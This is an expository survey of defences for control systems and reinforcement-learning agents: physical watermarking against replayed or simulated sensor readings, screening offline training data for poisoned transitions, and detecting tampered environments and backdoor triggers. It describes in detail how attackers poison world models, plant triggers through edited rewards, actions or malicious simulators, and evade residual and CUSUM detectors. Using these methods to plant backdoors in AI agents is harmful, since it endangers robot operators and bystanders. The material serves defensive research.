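In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence now known as physical watermarking. The agent adds a small, secret random variation to each command and checks whether the readings respond to it.

In the heated room, where x' = 0.9x + 0.1a plus noise, suppose the agent follows the policy a = −x but tosses a coin at each step to add either 0.1 or −0.1 to the command. This watermark moves the next temperature up or down by 0.01, as much as the noise typically does. The defender knows the full command and includes it in the prediction, so without tampering the residual is still just the noise. As *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains for a similar system, that residual is uncorrelated with the watermark.

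A replayed reading responds to the coin toss from the time of the recording, but the prediction uses the latest toss. The residual is therefore the old noise plus 0.1 × (old variation − new variation):

| Old variation | New variation | Added to the residual |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.02 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

During a replay, the residual averages −0.01 when the new variation is positive and +0.01 when it is negative. The defender reverses the sign of the residual whenever the variation is negative, then averages the results. This average stays near zero without an attack but is about −0.01 under a replay, which after nine steps is three standard deviations from normal.

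The variation also disturbs the room, increasing the typical temperature swing from 0.017 to 0.024. Halving the variation reduces the swing to 0.019, but the same test then takes 36 steps. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, also give up some control performance to detect attacks. In a simulation with four water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues studied watermarks that worsened the controller's objective by between 10% and 100%. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark during operation, based on the latest measurements and the detector's confidence that an attack is under way.

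When actions are discrete, the agent can vary its choice of action instead. Tang, Song and Gupta do this in *Dynamic Watermarking for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which develops work they first presented in *A Dynamic Watermarking Algorithm for Finite Markov Decision Problems* (2021). Their method raises an alarm as soon as it finds an impossible transition. Suppose the cart's agent secretly replaces 5% of its "forward" commands with "stay". An old recording will usually show the cart moving at those steps, which is impossible after "stay". The first such contradiction comes after about 23 steps on average, and the variation makes each trip only about 5% longer. An agent whose policy is already random gets this protection without added variation, as long as the attacker can't predict its choices.

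### An attacker who simulates the room

An attacker who controls a sensor can also fabricate its readings. Satchidanandan and Kumar describe an attacker who knows the policy and the dynamics, and so can work out the agent's next command from the last reported reading without seeing the command. The attacker then simulates the system's response, generating new noise for it. This is essentially the perfect attack that Franzmeyer and colleagues formalised six years later.

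A watermark stops this sensor from working out the exact command. Satchidanandan and Kumar propose two tests of the readings. One predicts each reading from the full command, and the other predicts it from the policy's command alone, leaving out the secret variation. In the heated room, the squared residuals should average 0.0001 in the first test and 0.0002 in the second. A sensor that ignores the variation can choose how much noise to invent, but it always fails at least one test:

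| Invented noise | Full command (normal: 0.0001) | Policy's command alone (normal: 0.0002) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0 |
| The normal amount | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Twice the normal variance | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if the readings pass both tests in the long run, the average squared distortion that the sensor adds to the noise must be zero. In a system that settles down by itself, such as the heated room, the average squared difference between the reported and true temperatures must also be zero. These averages are taken over unlimited time, so the result does not rule out a brief false report, however large. To catch one, a defender needs versions of the tests that work over short periods.

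The insulated room does not settle down, but the constant shift still passes both tests. Weerakkody and colleagues note more generally that watermarking fails against attacks whose effect on the residuals does not depend on the agent's inputs.

### A camera-guided robot arm

These calculations use a known formula, which is not available for camera images. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) combines a watermark with a learned model. In its simulation, a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. One network compresses each camera image into 64 numbers, and another predicts those numbers four steps ahead from the watermarked commands. The detector compares the predictions with the images it receives and updates the estimated probability of an attack.

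The replayed images came from runs that started in matching states, so the replay did not begin with a visible jump. With the watermark, the detector caught 29 of 30 replays after a median delay of 1.23 seconds, or about 37 steps. It also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 clean runs, which is far too often for practical use.

Without the watermark, the detector caught none of the 30 replays and raised no false alarms. This comparison may exaggerate the watermark's value, because the detector's model of an attack differs from its model of normal operation only in the extra variance the watermark causes. If the detector's settings reflected that the watermark was off, the two models were identical, and its estimated probability of an attack could never rise above the initial 1%. A different kind of passive detector might have caught some of the replays.

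In a separate test, Parameshwaran and colleagues connected the alarm to an emergency stop that relies on the robot arm's own position and speed sensors, which they assume the attacker cannot reach. The robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 replay runs without the stop and in none with it, although two of the 30 stops came before the attack had begun. The trusted sensors might make the watermark unnecessary for this attack, since a defender could compare their readings directly with the robot arm's position in the image.

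### An attacker who reads the commands

Watermarking works only if the attacker doesn't learn the random variation in time to use it. If an attacker in the heated room reads each full command before sending the next false reading, they can calculate 0.9x + 0.1a, where x is the last false reading and a is the full command, and add normal noise. The false temperature then responds to every coin toss exactly as a real one would, and both variance tests give their normal results. Tang and colleagues recognise the same limit for finite MDPs, where an attacker who knows the chosen action can draw a false next state from the true dynamics.

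A watermark works only if its values are secret, so it does not stop the perfect attack of Franzmeyer and colleagues, who assume that the attacker sees the agent's actions. Pasqualetti and colleagues likewise proved that test signals do not help against an attacker who knows the whole system.

Encrypting the commands hides them from an eavesdropper on the network, but not from an attacker inside the heater, because the heater has to decrypt the commands to carry them out. If that attacker cannot also falsify the readings, the defender still sees how the room really responds. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) studies such compromised actuators in MDPs.

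If the attacker can both read the commands and falsify the readings, the defender can instead make part of the dynamics secret, which Weerakkody and colleagues call a moving target. In the heated room, the defender could install a small box with its own thermometer and vents that open and close in a secret random sequence. The temperature in the box depends on the room, the heater and the vents, so an attacker who doesn't know the vent positions cannot forge a matching reading. Weerakkody and colleagues tested this by adding four such extra states and two sensors to their simulated water tanks. An attacker who knew only the probabilities of the secret settings was easy to detect, but one who knew the settings themselves changed the water levels significantly and stayed completely hidden.

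## Screening training records for altered transitions

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from stored records, so the defender cannot secretly vary the commands and check how the environment responds. However, the defender has more time and can examine the whole log in any order before training. A false alarm also does less harm, because it leads to discarding a record rather than stopping a robot.

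### Checking each record against the next

A defender can compare the next state in each record (s, a, r, s') with a reference model's prediction. If the records are in chronological order, they can also look for structural mismatches, where the next state in one record differs from the current state in the following one. The table shows three records from the cart, without their rewards, and three ways of altering them.

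| Version | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | What the checks find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, forward, 41 | 41, forward, 42 | 42, forward, 42 | An ordinary slip in record 3 |
| One entry edited | 40, forward, 40 | 41, forward, 42 | 42, forward, 42 | Record 1 ends at 40, but record 2 starts at 41 |
| Both copies edited | 40, forward, 40 | 40, forward, 42 | 42, forward, 42 | An impossible move of 2 cm in record 2 |
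| Slip moved | 40, forward, 40 | 40, forward, 41 | 41, forward, 42 | An ordinary slip in record 1 |

Editing one entry makes record 1 look like a slip, which is plausible under a reference model, but record 1 then no longer matches record 2. Editing both copies of the position removes this mismatch but moves the discrepancy into the next transition. To hide the tampering completely, the attacker has to keep editing until the false positions match the true ones again, as in the last row. An attacker who did this throughout a dataset could make the rail look slippery only at 40 cm. The total number of slips would stay normal, so the defender would have to count slips separately at each position.

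In the heated room, raising one recorded next temperature by 0.05 gives the defender 12.5 nats of evidence. Raising both copies so that the records match adds a second residual of −0.045 and brings the total to about 22.6 nats, almost twice as much. The attacker could avoid the second residual by letting the false temperature return gradually to the true one, but would have to alter about 15 more readings.

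Many training programs store transitions as separate records and shuffle them, so the defender can no longer compare consecutive transitions or look for changes that build up over time. The defender can sometimes restore the order by matching each record's next state to the current state of another record. Sensor readings with many decimal places rarely repeat exactly, so a next state normally has one exact match, and an edited one has none. This doesn't work if the dataset contains only a random sample of the transitions, because many unedited states also lack a match. Storing a run number and a step number with each record is a simple way to keep the order.

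Other datasets store each state only once, in a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The defender then has no second copy to compare, but every edited state alters two transitions.

### Three screening methods

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested three defences against altered training data for world models. A world model is a learned model of the environment's dynamics. An agent plans by using it to predict the results of many possible action sequences, then takes the first action of the best one and plans again.

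Residual filtering applies the usual reference-model test to stored data, discarding each record whose next state is too far from the model's prediction. It checks each record separately, so it also works on shuffled data.

CUSUM requires the records to be in order. The version Hu and colleagues tested adds up how much each residual exceeds the median in clean trajectories, minus a small allowance, instead of adding up log-likelihood ratios. It flags the whole trajectory if the highest score exceeds a threshold chosen on other clean trajectories.

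TRIM repeatedly discards the records that fit worst. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced it for regression, where a model learns to predict a number. It needs no clean reference, only a mostly clean dataset and an estimate of how many records are clean:

1. Choose that many records at random and fit a model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those left out.
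3. Keep the same number of records, this time those with the smallest residuals, and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

For example, suppose five records from the heated room start at x = 0 with the heater at setting 1, so the next temperature should be about 0.1. The four genuine readings are 0.080, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.110, which average 0.100. An attacker has altered the fifth, and TRIM keeps four of the five records.

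| Altered reading | Average of all five | Reading TRIM discards | Average after TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.115 | 0.103 | 0.080 | 0.109 |

In the second case, the altered reading is close to most of the genuine ones, so TRIM discards a genuine reading instead. The estimate is then worse than it would be without screening.

For ordinary linear regression, TRIM guarantees a limit on the error of the best solution to its optimisation problem. If there are at most a fifth as many altered records as clean ones, that solution's mean squared error on most of the clean records is at most 1.25 times the error without poisoning. However, the algorithm may not find that solution. The guarantee also limits only the average prediction error, and a planner can lose a lot of reward from a small error in an important state.

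TRIM's results also depend on the defender's estimate of how many records were altered. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found that TRIM leaves altered records in the data if this estimate is too low and discards useful genuine ones if it is too high. They propose running TRIM with several estimates and choosing among the results.

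### Altered data for a world model

Hu and colleagues started with a world model trained on a million clean transitions and updated it with 5,000 new transitions. The attacker could change the next state in up to 10% of the new transitions, but not the current state, action or reward. In the main tests, the attacker also knew the world model's exact parameters.

The attacker looks for false dynamics that would lead the planner to make bad decisions, then alters records so that normal training moves the world model towards those dynamics. An adjustable penalty keeps the alterations about as large as the model's normal prediction errors.

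The table gives results for four simulated tasks, averaged over ten runs. The deviation of the data is the average distance between the original model's predictions and the recorded next states, relative to the size of the predictions. The model's error is a similar measure, taken on real transitions while the agent is working.

| Task | Return, clean → poisoned | Deviation of the data, clean → altered | Model's error, clean → poisoned |
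|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes an object | 1,784 → 1,641 | 0.080 → 0.081 | 0.080 → 0.171 |
| Robot arm plays soccer | 1,724 → 1,479 | 0.046 → 0.051 | 0.033 → 0.064 |
| Dog runs | 637 → 478 | 0.051 → 0.052 | 0.052 → 0.064 |
| Humanoid walks | 868 → 775 | 0.090 → 0.090 | 0.092 → 0.110 |

The average deviation barely changed in most tasks, but it covers all 5,000 records, and the attacker altered only a tenth of them. For soccer, the rise from 0.046 to 0.051 means that the altered records deviated by about 0.05 more on average, which roughly doubled their deviation. A residual filter might catch some of these. On the push task, the more precise averages are 0.0799 and 0.0805, so the altered records deviated by only about 0.006 more on average.

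On the push task, CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.864 when the attacker put little weight on hiding. It flagged 20 of 50 altered trajectories and 3 of 50 clean ones. When the attacker kept the changes within normal prediction error, the AUROC fell to 0.509, and CUSUM flagged only 4 of the 50 altered trajectories. On the walking task, the AUROC for similarly hidden changes was 0.520, but with only ten altered and ten clean trajectories. Hu and colleagues report CUSUM results only for these two tasks. The attack hardly changed the average deviation on either, so CUSUM might do better on soccer.

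Their CUSUM also does not use the direction of each residual, although the world model describes each state with 512 numbers. Alterations that move the model towards the same false dynamics may shift similar transitions in similar directions, and a detector that compared directions might find this pattern. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not rule out stronger detectors.

TRIM made the damage worse in a separate test on the walking task, which used a looser limit on the alterations. The average return was 866 without poisoning, 521 with poisoning, and 183 when TRIM was applied during training on the poisoned data. The researchers suspect that the altered records caused TRIM to discard clean ones, as in the five-record example.

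TRIM may also have done some harm by itself, because it discarded 20% of the records when the attacker had altered only 10%. It lowered the return under a simpler attack too, from 727 to 599. The returns had standard deviations of 200 or more across episodes under both attacks, so the size of TRIM's effect is uncertain.

### What still favours the defender

Hu and colleagues also tested an attack that keeps neighbouring records consistent by changing both copies of each altered state. On the walking task, the return was 784, compared with 775 for the original attack. They describe the consistent attack as weaker, but the comparison is not direct because the attacker selected 5% of the transitions instead of 10%.

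The consistent attack was also more conspicuous: the data deviated by 0.102 on average, compared with 0.090 for the original attack. Changing both copies of a state alters two transitions, so the attack affected about 10% of the records. If the clean data were similar in both tests, each affected record deviated by about 0.12 more than under the original attack, which is more than the normal deviation. This agrees with the heated-room calculation, in which the consistent edit leaves a second residual. The researchers did not report how well CUSUM detects this version.

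A defender can also check the world model after training. In all twelve tasks of the main experiment, the poisoned model's error on real transitions was higher than the original model's. On the push task, the error more than doubled, from 0.080 to 0.171. By then the model has already learned from the altered data, so the defender should run this check in a simulator or a supervised trial before relying on the model.

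A larger error does not prove that someone tampered with the data deliberately. Random changes to the push data raised the error to 0.176 and lowered the return to 1,476, a worse result than the deliberate attack produced. Updating the model may also raise the error, because the clean figures come from the model before it received any new data. A poisoned agent may also visit states that the original agent rarely reached, where even a model trained on clean data would make larger errors. Testing both models on the same held-out clean transitions would remove the difference in states, but it could miss errors in the unfamiliar ones.

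An attack can also reduce the return without increasing the model's prediction error. In an additional test where a simulated hand turned a key, the average return fell from 1,125 to 940 while the error fell from 0.19 to 0.11, though this was a single run with widely varying returns. A defender should measure the return as well as the prediction error. The drop in the dog's return from 637 to 478, for example, should be obvious after a few trial runs.

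Collecting more clean data reduces the damage even if the defender cannot identify the altered records. Hu and colleagues kept the number of altered records at 500 and increased the dataset from 5,000 to 25,000 records. The return on the walking task rose from 521 to 679, recovering a little less than half of the return lost to the attack. The additional data helps only if the attacker cannot alter it too.

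### Finding data to trust

A residual filter is only as reliable as the data used to build its reference model. A defender can detect later edits to that data by computing a cryptographic hash of each record as soon as it arrives and storing the hashes securely. An edited record will no longer match its stored hash. However, hashing can't detect false readings that a sensor sent before the record was hashed.

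Other methods need only a small set of clean trajectories. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish these from the main dataset. If the classifier gives a trajectory a probability d of being from the clean set, that trajectory gets a weight of d/(1 − d) when the agent learns to copy the recorded actions. A probability of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 0.11, so suspicious trajectories have little influence.

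A genuine trajectory also receives a low weight if nothing like it appears in the clean set. *dataRLsec* (2026), which evaluates the same method, warns that the clean set must be reliable and representative, and that such a set may not be available in some fields. For a robot, the missing trajectories may be falls or near-collisions, which are rare but important to learn from.

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, measured how much discarding unusual transitions can harm training, using data that had not been tampered with. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop. Besides a small dataset from this robot, they had half a million records of it acting at random and half a million records of expert behaviour from a robot with a larger head. A filter that selected a quarter of the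 records by their dynamics kept only random behaviour, and the resulting policy scored 39. A filter that also considered the value of the recorded actions kept some of the expert data, and its policy scored 67.

A filter that considers value is riskier when the data may have been tampered with, because an attacker could raise the rewards in altered records to make the filter more likely to keep them.

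### Repairing records

Discarding bad records can remove a large share of the data. Each state belongs to two transitions, so if 30% of the states are corrupted at random, only about 49% of the transitions have two clean states.

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs suspicious records without needing a clean reference set. It adds so much noise to all the data that clean and corrupted records become hard to tell apart, then trains a neural network to estimate the noise. When applied to the original records, this network gives higher noise estimates for the corrupted ones. *ADG* then trains a second network on the records that look clean and uses it to correct each suspicious record based on the steps before and after it.

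The main tests corrupted 30% of the states by up to one standard deviation in each variable. Across twelve tasks, repairing randomly corrupted states raised the average score of implicit Q-learning, a standard algorithm, from 24.9 to 37.4. When the corruption was chosen to lower each state's estimated value, repair raised the score from 32.2 to 37.9.

Filtering alone did not consistently help. Repaired data gave better results than filtered data, even when the researchers also removed the corrupted records that the filter had missed. Stricter thresholds did not improve filtering and flagged more clean records.

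The network missed far fewer corrupted states when its input also included the three states before and after each one, and including more brought little further improvement. This is a strong reason not to shuffle records before screening them. But these corruptions were fairly large and did not adapt to the detector, so the results don't show how well the method would find alterations that stay within a world model's normal prediction error.

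### Limiting the damage without finding it

Certified training guarantees a minimum return even if some of the records are false. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that no small group of records can change the result much. One version of their guarantee is

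J(poisoned) ≥ e^−ε [J(clean) − bδ]

Here J is the expected return of a policy trained with this noise, b is the largest possible return, and ε and δ measure how much the altered records can influence training. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.69, a policy trained on the poisoned records has at least half the expected return of one trained on clean records.

For the Atari game Freeway, the method guarantees at least half of the return with up to 70 of the 976 trajectories (7.17%) poisoned. For Breakout, the limit is 2.05%. These limits apply to an attacker who alters whole trajectories, for example by interfering during data collection.

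An attacker who edits stored records can choose individual transitions from any trajectory. The method tolerates about ten times as many altered transitions as altered trajectories with the same guarantee. For Freeway, that would be roughly 700 of two million transitions, or 0.035%. Altering 10% of the records, as in the world-model experiments, would far exceed this limit.

The noise also reduces performance when nobody is attacking. On Freeway, it lowered the average return of one algorithm from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9. On Breakout, the highest noise level reduced another algorithm's return from 389 to 103. The guarantee is relative to this lower return, so half of it may be a poor result.

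### Generated training data

Some developers use a world model to generate extra training data for robots. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) demonstrates attacks that hide malicious prompts or altered dynamics in recordings that look safe. The recordings become harmful only when a world model uses them to generate new trajectories, which teach the robot dangerous behaviour.

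A defender therefore has to screen the generated trajectories as well as the original recordings. To do this, the defender needs measurements from the real robot or a separate model trained on trusted data. The world model that generated the trajectories is not a suitable reference, because its predictions will agree with them even if its dynamics are wrong.

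## Tampered training environments and hidden triggers

If an attacker alters the environment before training begins, every recorded transition follows the altered dynamics, so the log has no clean data for fitting a reference model.

Suppose an attacker greased the cart's rail before training began. A model fitted to the log learns a slip rate of 30%, and the residuals look normal throughout training. The discrepancy appears only when the cart moves to a clean rail, or when the defender sends the same commands to a trusted copy of the environment. On a clean rail, each forward command gives 0.116 nats of evidence against the learned slip rate. With T = 1,000, CUSUM would need about 60 commands to raise an alarm. The alarm shows that the two rails differ, but not that anyone tampered with the first one, because training environments often differ from the real one by accident.

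### Teaching a policy by changing the environment

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) worked out how little an attacker has to change an environment to make an agent adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker alters the rewards or the transition dynamics until that policy earns more on average than any other, by a fixed margin. The agent still plans or learns correctly, but for the altered environment. In their setting, an attacker who can alter the rewards freely always succeeds, but altering only the dynamics does not always work. For example, if every action earns the same reward everywhere, no change to the dynamics can make one policy better than another.

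They measure the cost of an attack by the distance between the altered environment and the original. For the dynamics, the distance for one state and action is

Σ_s' |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)|

where P̂ is the altered version of P. Raising the slip rate from 10% to 30% gives a distance of 0.4 for each forward command.

Rakhsha and colleagues treat a small distance between the real and tampered dynamics as a sign of stealth, but it doesn't reliably predict what a defender with a trusted reference would notice. Suppose the attacker instead makes 1% of forward commands push the cart back by a centimetre. The distance is only 0.02, a twentieth of the distance for the grease. But the real cart never moves back on a forward command, so the defender has proof of a difference after 100 forward commands on average. The grease never produces such proof, because the real cart also slips.

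The defender also has to test actions that the target policy doesn't take. Rakhsha and colleagues analyse a version of the reward attack that changes only the rewards for those actions. An agent that has learned the target policy then rarely receives a false reward. If the attacker wants the cart to wait at 40 cm, the log of the trained cart is full of "stay" commands with normal rewards. The evidence is in the logs from early training, when the cart was still trying other commands. A defender without those logs can send "forward" in the suspect environment and in a trusted copy, and compare the rewards.

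### Relabelled states

An attacker can also relabel the environment's states without changing the environment itself. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe an attacker who picks a permutation of the state labels at random and applies it to every observation during training. The attacker does not need to know the dynamics.

An example with three states shows why the agent cannot detect this from its own data. A train runs on a circular track with stations 1, 2 and 3. The command "advance" always moves it to the next station, but the agent does not initially know whether the order is 1→2→3→1 or 1→3→2→1. There are six ways to assign the three labels.

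| Relabelling | If the true order is 1→2→3→1, the agent sees | If the true order is 1→3→2→1, the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| None, or all three labels rotated (3 of 6 ways) | 1→2→3→1 | 1→3→2→1 |
| Two labels swapped (3 of 6 ways) | 1→3→2→1 | 1→2→3→1 |

The agent sees each order with probability 1/2, whichever order is true, so even an agent that knows exactly how the attack works can only guess the true order. More data does not help, because the attacker keeps the same labels throughout and the reported moves contain no irregularities.

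This guarantee covers only the state labels, because relabelling hides which state is which but preserves the structure of the dynamics. If the train sometimes failed to move, the agent would still learn the correct failure rate. The guarantee also holds only if the data contain no other clue to the labels. The altered trajectories that Lu and colleagues describe keep their original rewards, so if the three stations gave different rewards and the agent knew which gave which, it could match each reward to its station and undo the relabelling.

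Lu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the harm:

expected loss ≥ ε × P_e

Here P_e is the probability that the best possible guess about the true environment is wrong, and ε is the smallest loss from using a policy that is not optimal for the true environment. With two equally likely environments and no information, P_e is 1/2.

They also calculated the loss for a small example with three states and three commands. The two possible environments differed in which movement each command produced, and the attacker showed the agent one of them at random, regardless of which was real. The agent's best compromise policy lost 44.3% of the value it could have earned with full knowledge.

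That figure assumes the agent keeps its trained policy in the real environment. Both environments in the example are deterministic, and they never give the same result for the same state and command, so the agent could tell which one it is in from a single real transition. The attack is "invincible" only if the defender has no access to the real environment before the agent's performance there matters.

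### What a backdoor leaves in the training log

An attacker usually needs to alter only a small share of the training steps to plant a backdoor. The unaltered steps can then serve as a reference for checking the rest, as clean records do when a defender screens a mostly clean stored dataset.

The table shows how four kinds of attack could appear in the cart's log. In each case, the attacker wants the cart to drive back when the trigger appears. The normal reward at these positions is 0.

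| Attack | Policy's choice | Executed action | Line in the log | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker replaces the command before execution | forward | back | 40 with trigger, back, 1, 39 | Observation, reward, and an action the policy did not choose |
| The attacker edits the record afterwards | forward | forward | 40 with trigger, back, 1, 41 | Observation, reward, and an impossible transition |
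| The trigger is a normal state | back | back | 40, back, 1, 39 | Reward |
| The simulator overrides the command | forward | back | 40 with trigger, forward, 0, 39 | Observation and an impossible transition |

The most obvious trace is the trigger itself. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) gave the first demonstration of backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, using agents that played Atari games. Their trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of the screen. They needed it in as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or one in 4,000, so a person looking at random frames would probably miss it. A program that compared each frame with a prediction could check them all. Kiourti and colleagues inserted the patch at regular intervals, which would help a defender who had found a few examples find the rest.

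The second trace is the reward. In triggered states, Kiourti and colleagues set it to 1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other action. These values lie within the normal range of the scaled rewards, so a defender would have to recompute each reward to find the false ones.

A backdoor attack that keeps its rewards within the normal range can fail. If the agent's usual action leads to a long series of future rewards, a single bonus of 1 cannot make a disastrous action look better. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) removed the limit on rewards from *TrojDRL* and a later attack in the Atari game Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1. The attacks then produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. A detector that flags every reward outside the normal range would catch these rewards without any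 false alarms.

Their own attack passes this check because it keeps the rewards within the range and also changes the recorded actions. After each run, the attacker finds steps where the agent did well, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the attacker's choice. The agent learns that this action led to the good result. In five of seven test environments, the trained agent took the attacker's action every time the trigger appeared.

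The edited actions were never executed, so the recorded next state resulted from a different action. A reference model that takes the action as input can detect the mismatch if the two actions have different effects. This check would probably be weak in the game Breakout, where a single move often has little effect. A copy of the commands saved outside the training machine would expose the edit even if both actions had the same effect.

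In the stronger version of *TrojDRL*, the attacker replaces the agent's action before the environment receives it, and the training data contain the replacement, so the transition matches the logged action. A defender can detect the swap only by recording the policy's output before the attacker can change it and comparing that record with the logged action. The weaker version alters only observations and rewards, so this comparison would not help.

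Filtering the trigger out of the observation is not a reliable substitute for these checks. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato tested a defence that learns what clean images have in common and filters out the rest. With an ordinary trigger, the defence reduced their attack's success rate to 18%. They then trained an agent to respond to what was left of the trigger after filtering. No setting of the filter could stop this attack without ruining the agent's normal performance.

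Some triggers look like normal observations. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, used a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. Their trigger was a group of lava squares in the shape of a T or a cross, which is a valid layout for the game. They changed only the reward, so that when the agent saw the pattern, it earned a positive reward only by stepping into it. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 runs without the pattern and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 runs with it.

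Every observation and transition in that training log is genuine, but recomputing the rewards would expose the attack, because the game's rules do not reward an agent for entering lava. A defender who receives only the trained agent cannot do this check, because they do not have the logged rewards.

### A simulator that overrides commands

Rathbun and colleagues studied untrusted simulators in 2026 that leave the reward unchanged. The simulator shows the agent a trigger on a few steps in every hundred or thousand. If the agent doesn't respond with the action the attacker chose, the simulator ignores the agent's commands for a few steps and executes random ones. If the agent does take the attacker's action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and does not advance the simulation. The agent learns that taking the attacker's action when it sees the trigger avoids a period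 of poor results.

The simulator applies the true dynamics to the action it executes, and the user's own code computes the correct reward for the resulting transition. However, the executed action can differ from the commanded one, as it can when an attacker hijacks a motor. A defender who tests only whether objects fall, slide and collide properly will not detect this discrepancy.

In robot-control tasks, the trigger appeared in 1% of training steps, and the simulator overrode commands in a further 0.19% to 2.3%. In four Atari games, the trigger appeared in 0.3% of steps, and the simulator overrode commands in 0.12% to 0.23%. In every task that used the main training algorithm, the trained agents took the attacker's action in more than 92% of triggered states. Their normal performance stayed close to that of clean agents in most tasks. Rathbun and colleagues also transferred the policies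 to two physical robots. One, a small wheeled robot, normally waited for another robot to cross an intersection but drove into it when a plus-shaped piece of foam hung in view.

Overriding even a small share of commands can leave plenty of evidence. For a simulated one-legged robot, the share was 0.3% of two million steps, or about 6,000. Suppose a simulator for the cart overrode the same number of "forward" commands and chose at random between forward, stay and back. About 1,800 of those steps would move the cart back, which is impossible after a forward command. A defender could find them by running each logged command in a trusted simulator from the same starting state. A model fitted to the suspect simulator's own data might also work, because most of the data would show the correct response to each command.

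The steps that do not advance the simulation also leave a trace, because two consecutive observations are identical except for the trigger, even though the agent sent a command between them. A moving robot cannot stay in exactly the same position. As training continues, the agent takes the attacker's action more often, so these repeats should become more common and overridden commands rarer. A defender who has only part of the log should therefore look mainly for overridden commands if it is the early part and for repeated observations if it is the late part.

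The main difficulty in detecting tampering is that legitimate simulators also include deliberate irregularities. In domain randomisation, developers vary the images, physics and actions during training so that the agent can cope with the differences between simulation and reality. Rathbun and colleagues argue that a malicious developer could hide the trigger among simulated sensor faults and the overridden commands among ordinary random actions. If a simulator is documented as replacing 5% of commands, it will produce about 30,000 backward moves in two million forward commands, and the developer could include the malicious ones in that total.

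A defender can switch off the randomisation for a test, but a malicious developer could make the same switch disable the attack. It may work better to look for a pattern in the random actions, because these overrides follow a particular observation and a particular kind of response, while ordinary randomisation does not depend on what the agent has just seen or done. Rathbun and colleagues also suggest looking for correlations between the triggers, the disturbed states and the attacker's action, but did not build a detector that does this. They expect it will be hard to keep false alarms rare, especially when training uses thousands of simulations at once.

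For now they recommend using open-source or in-house simulators and checking the code, though they note that this is not infallible. Unlike testing the transitions, reading the code can reveal a rule that overrides commands even if that rule has not yet taken effect in any logged run.

### Acting on a predicted state

A defender who has to use an agent that may already carry a backdoor can try to keep the trigger out of its observations. The defence in *Recover Triggered States* does this in four steps:

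1. Run the suspect agent in a clean environment and record its transitions.
2. Train a model to predict the next state from the previous state and action.
3. During deployment, measure the distance between each received state and the prediction.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, let the agent act on the predicted state instead of the received one.

After a replacement, the next prediction starts from a predicted state, so errors can build up. A small error in the state can also make the policy choose a very different action, which leads to a larger error at the next step.

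Chen and colleagues addressed this by training the model for two goals at once. It minimises

‖s' − T(s,a)‖ + ‖a' − π(T(s,a))‖

where T(s,a) is the predicted state, s' is the real next state, and a' is the action the agent took there. The first term makes the predicted state accurate. The second makes the policy respond to the prediction as it would to the real state.

They tested the defence on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with agents from two stages of training. The attacker showed the trigger for two consecutive steps in every twenty.

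| Agent | Return without attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, ordinary model | Attack, model trained for both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 500,000 training steps | 1,523 | 112 | 113 | 1,341 |
| After 800,000 training steps | 2,994 | 64 | 679 | 3,085 |
| Average share of performance kept | 100% | 4.74% | 15.01% | 95.49% |

The average of 95.49% combines 88% for the first agent with 103% for the second. The ordinary model barely helped the first agent, even though it predicted that agent's states more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 compared with 0.31 for the other model. The average error in the resulting action was 0.35 with the ordinary model and only 0.08 with the other. In this test, preserving the agent's decisions mattered more than predicting the state precisely.

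The ordinary model did much better when the trigger appeared for only one step in twenty, with agents keeping 86.59% of their performance on average, compared with 57.57% without a defence. Longer attacks would force the agent to rely on predictions for longer, but Chen and colleagues did not report tests of more than two steps in a row. All their results come from one simulated robot.

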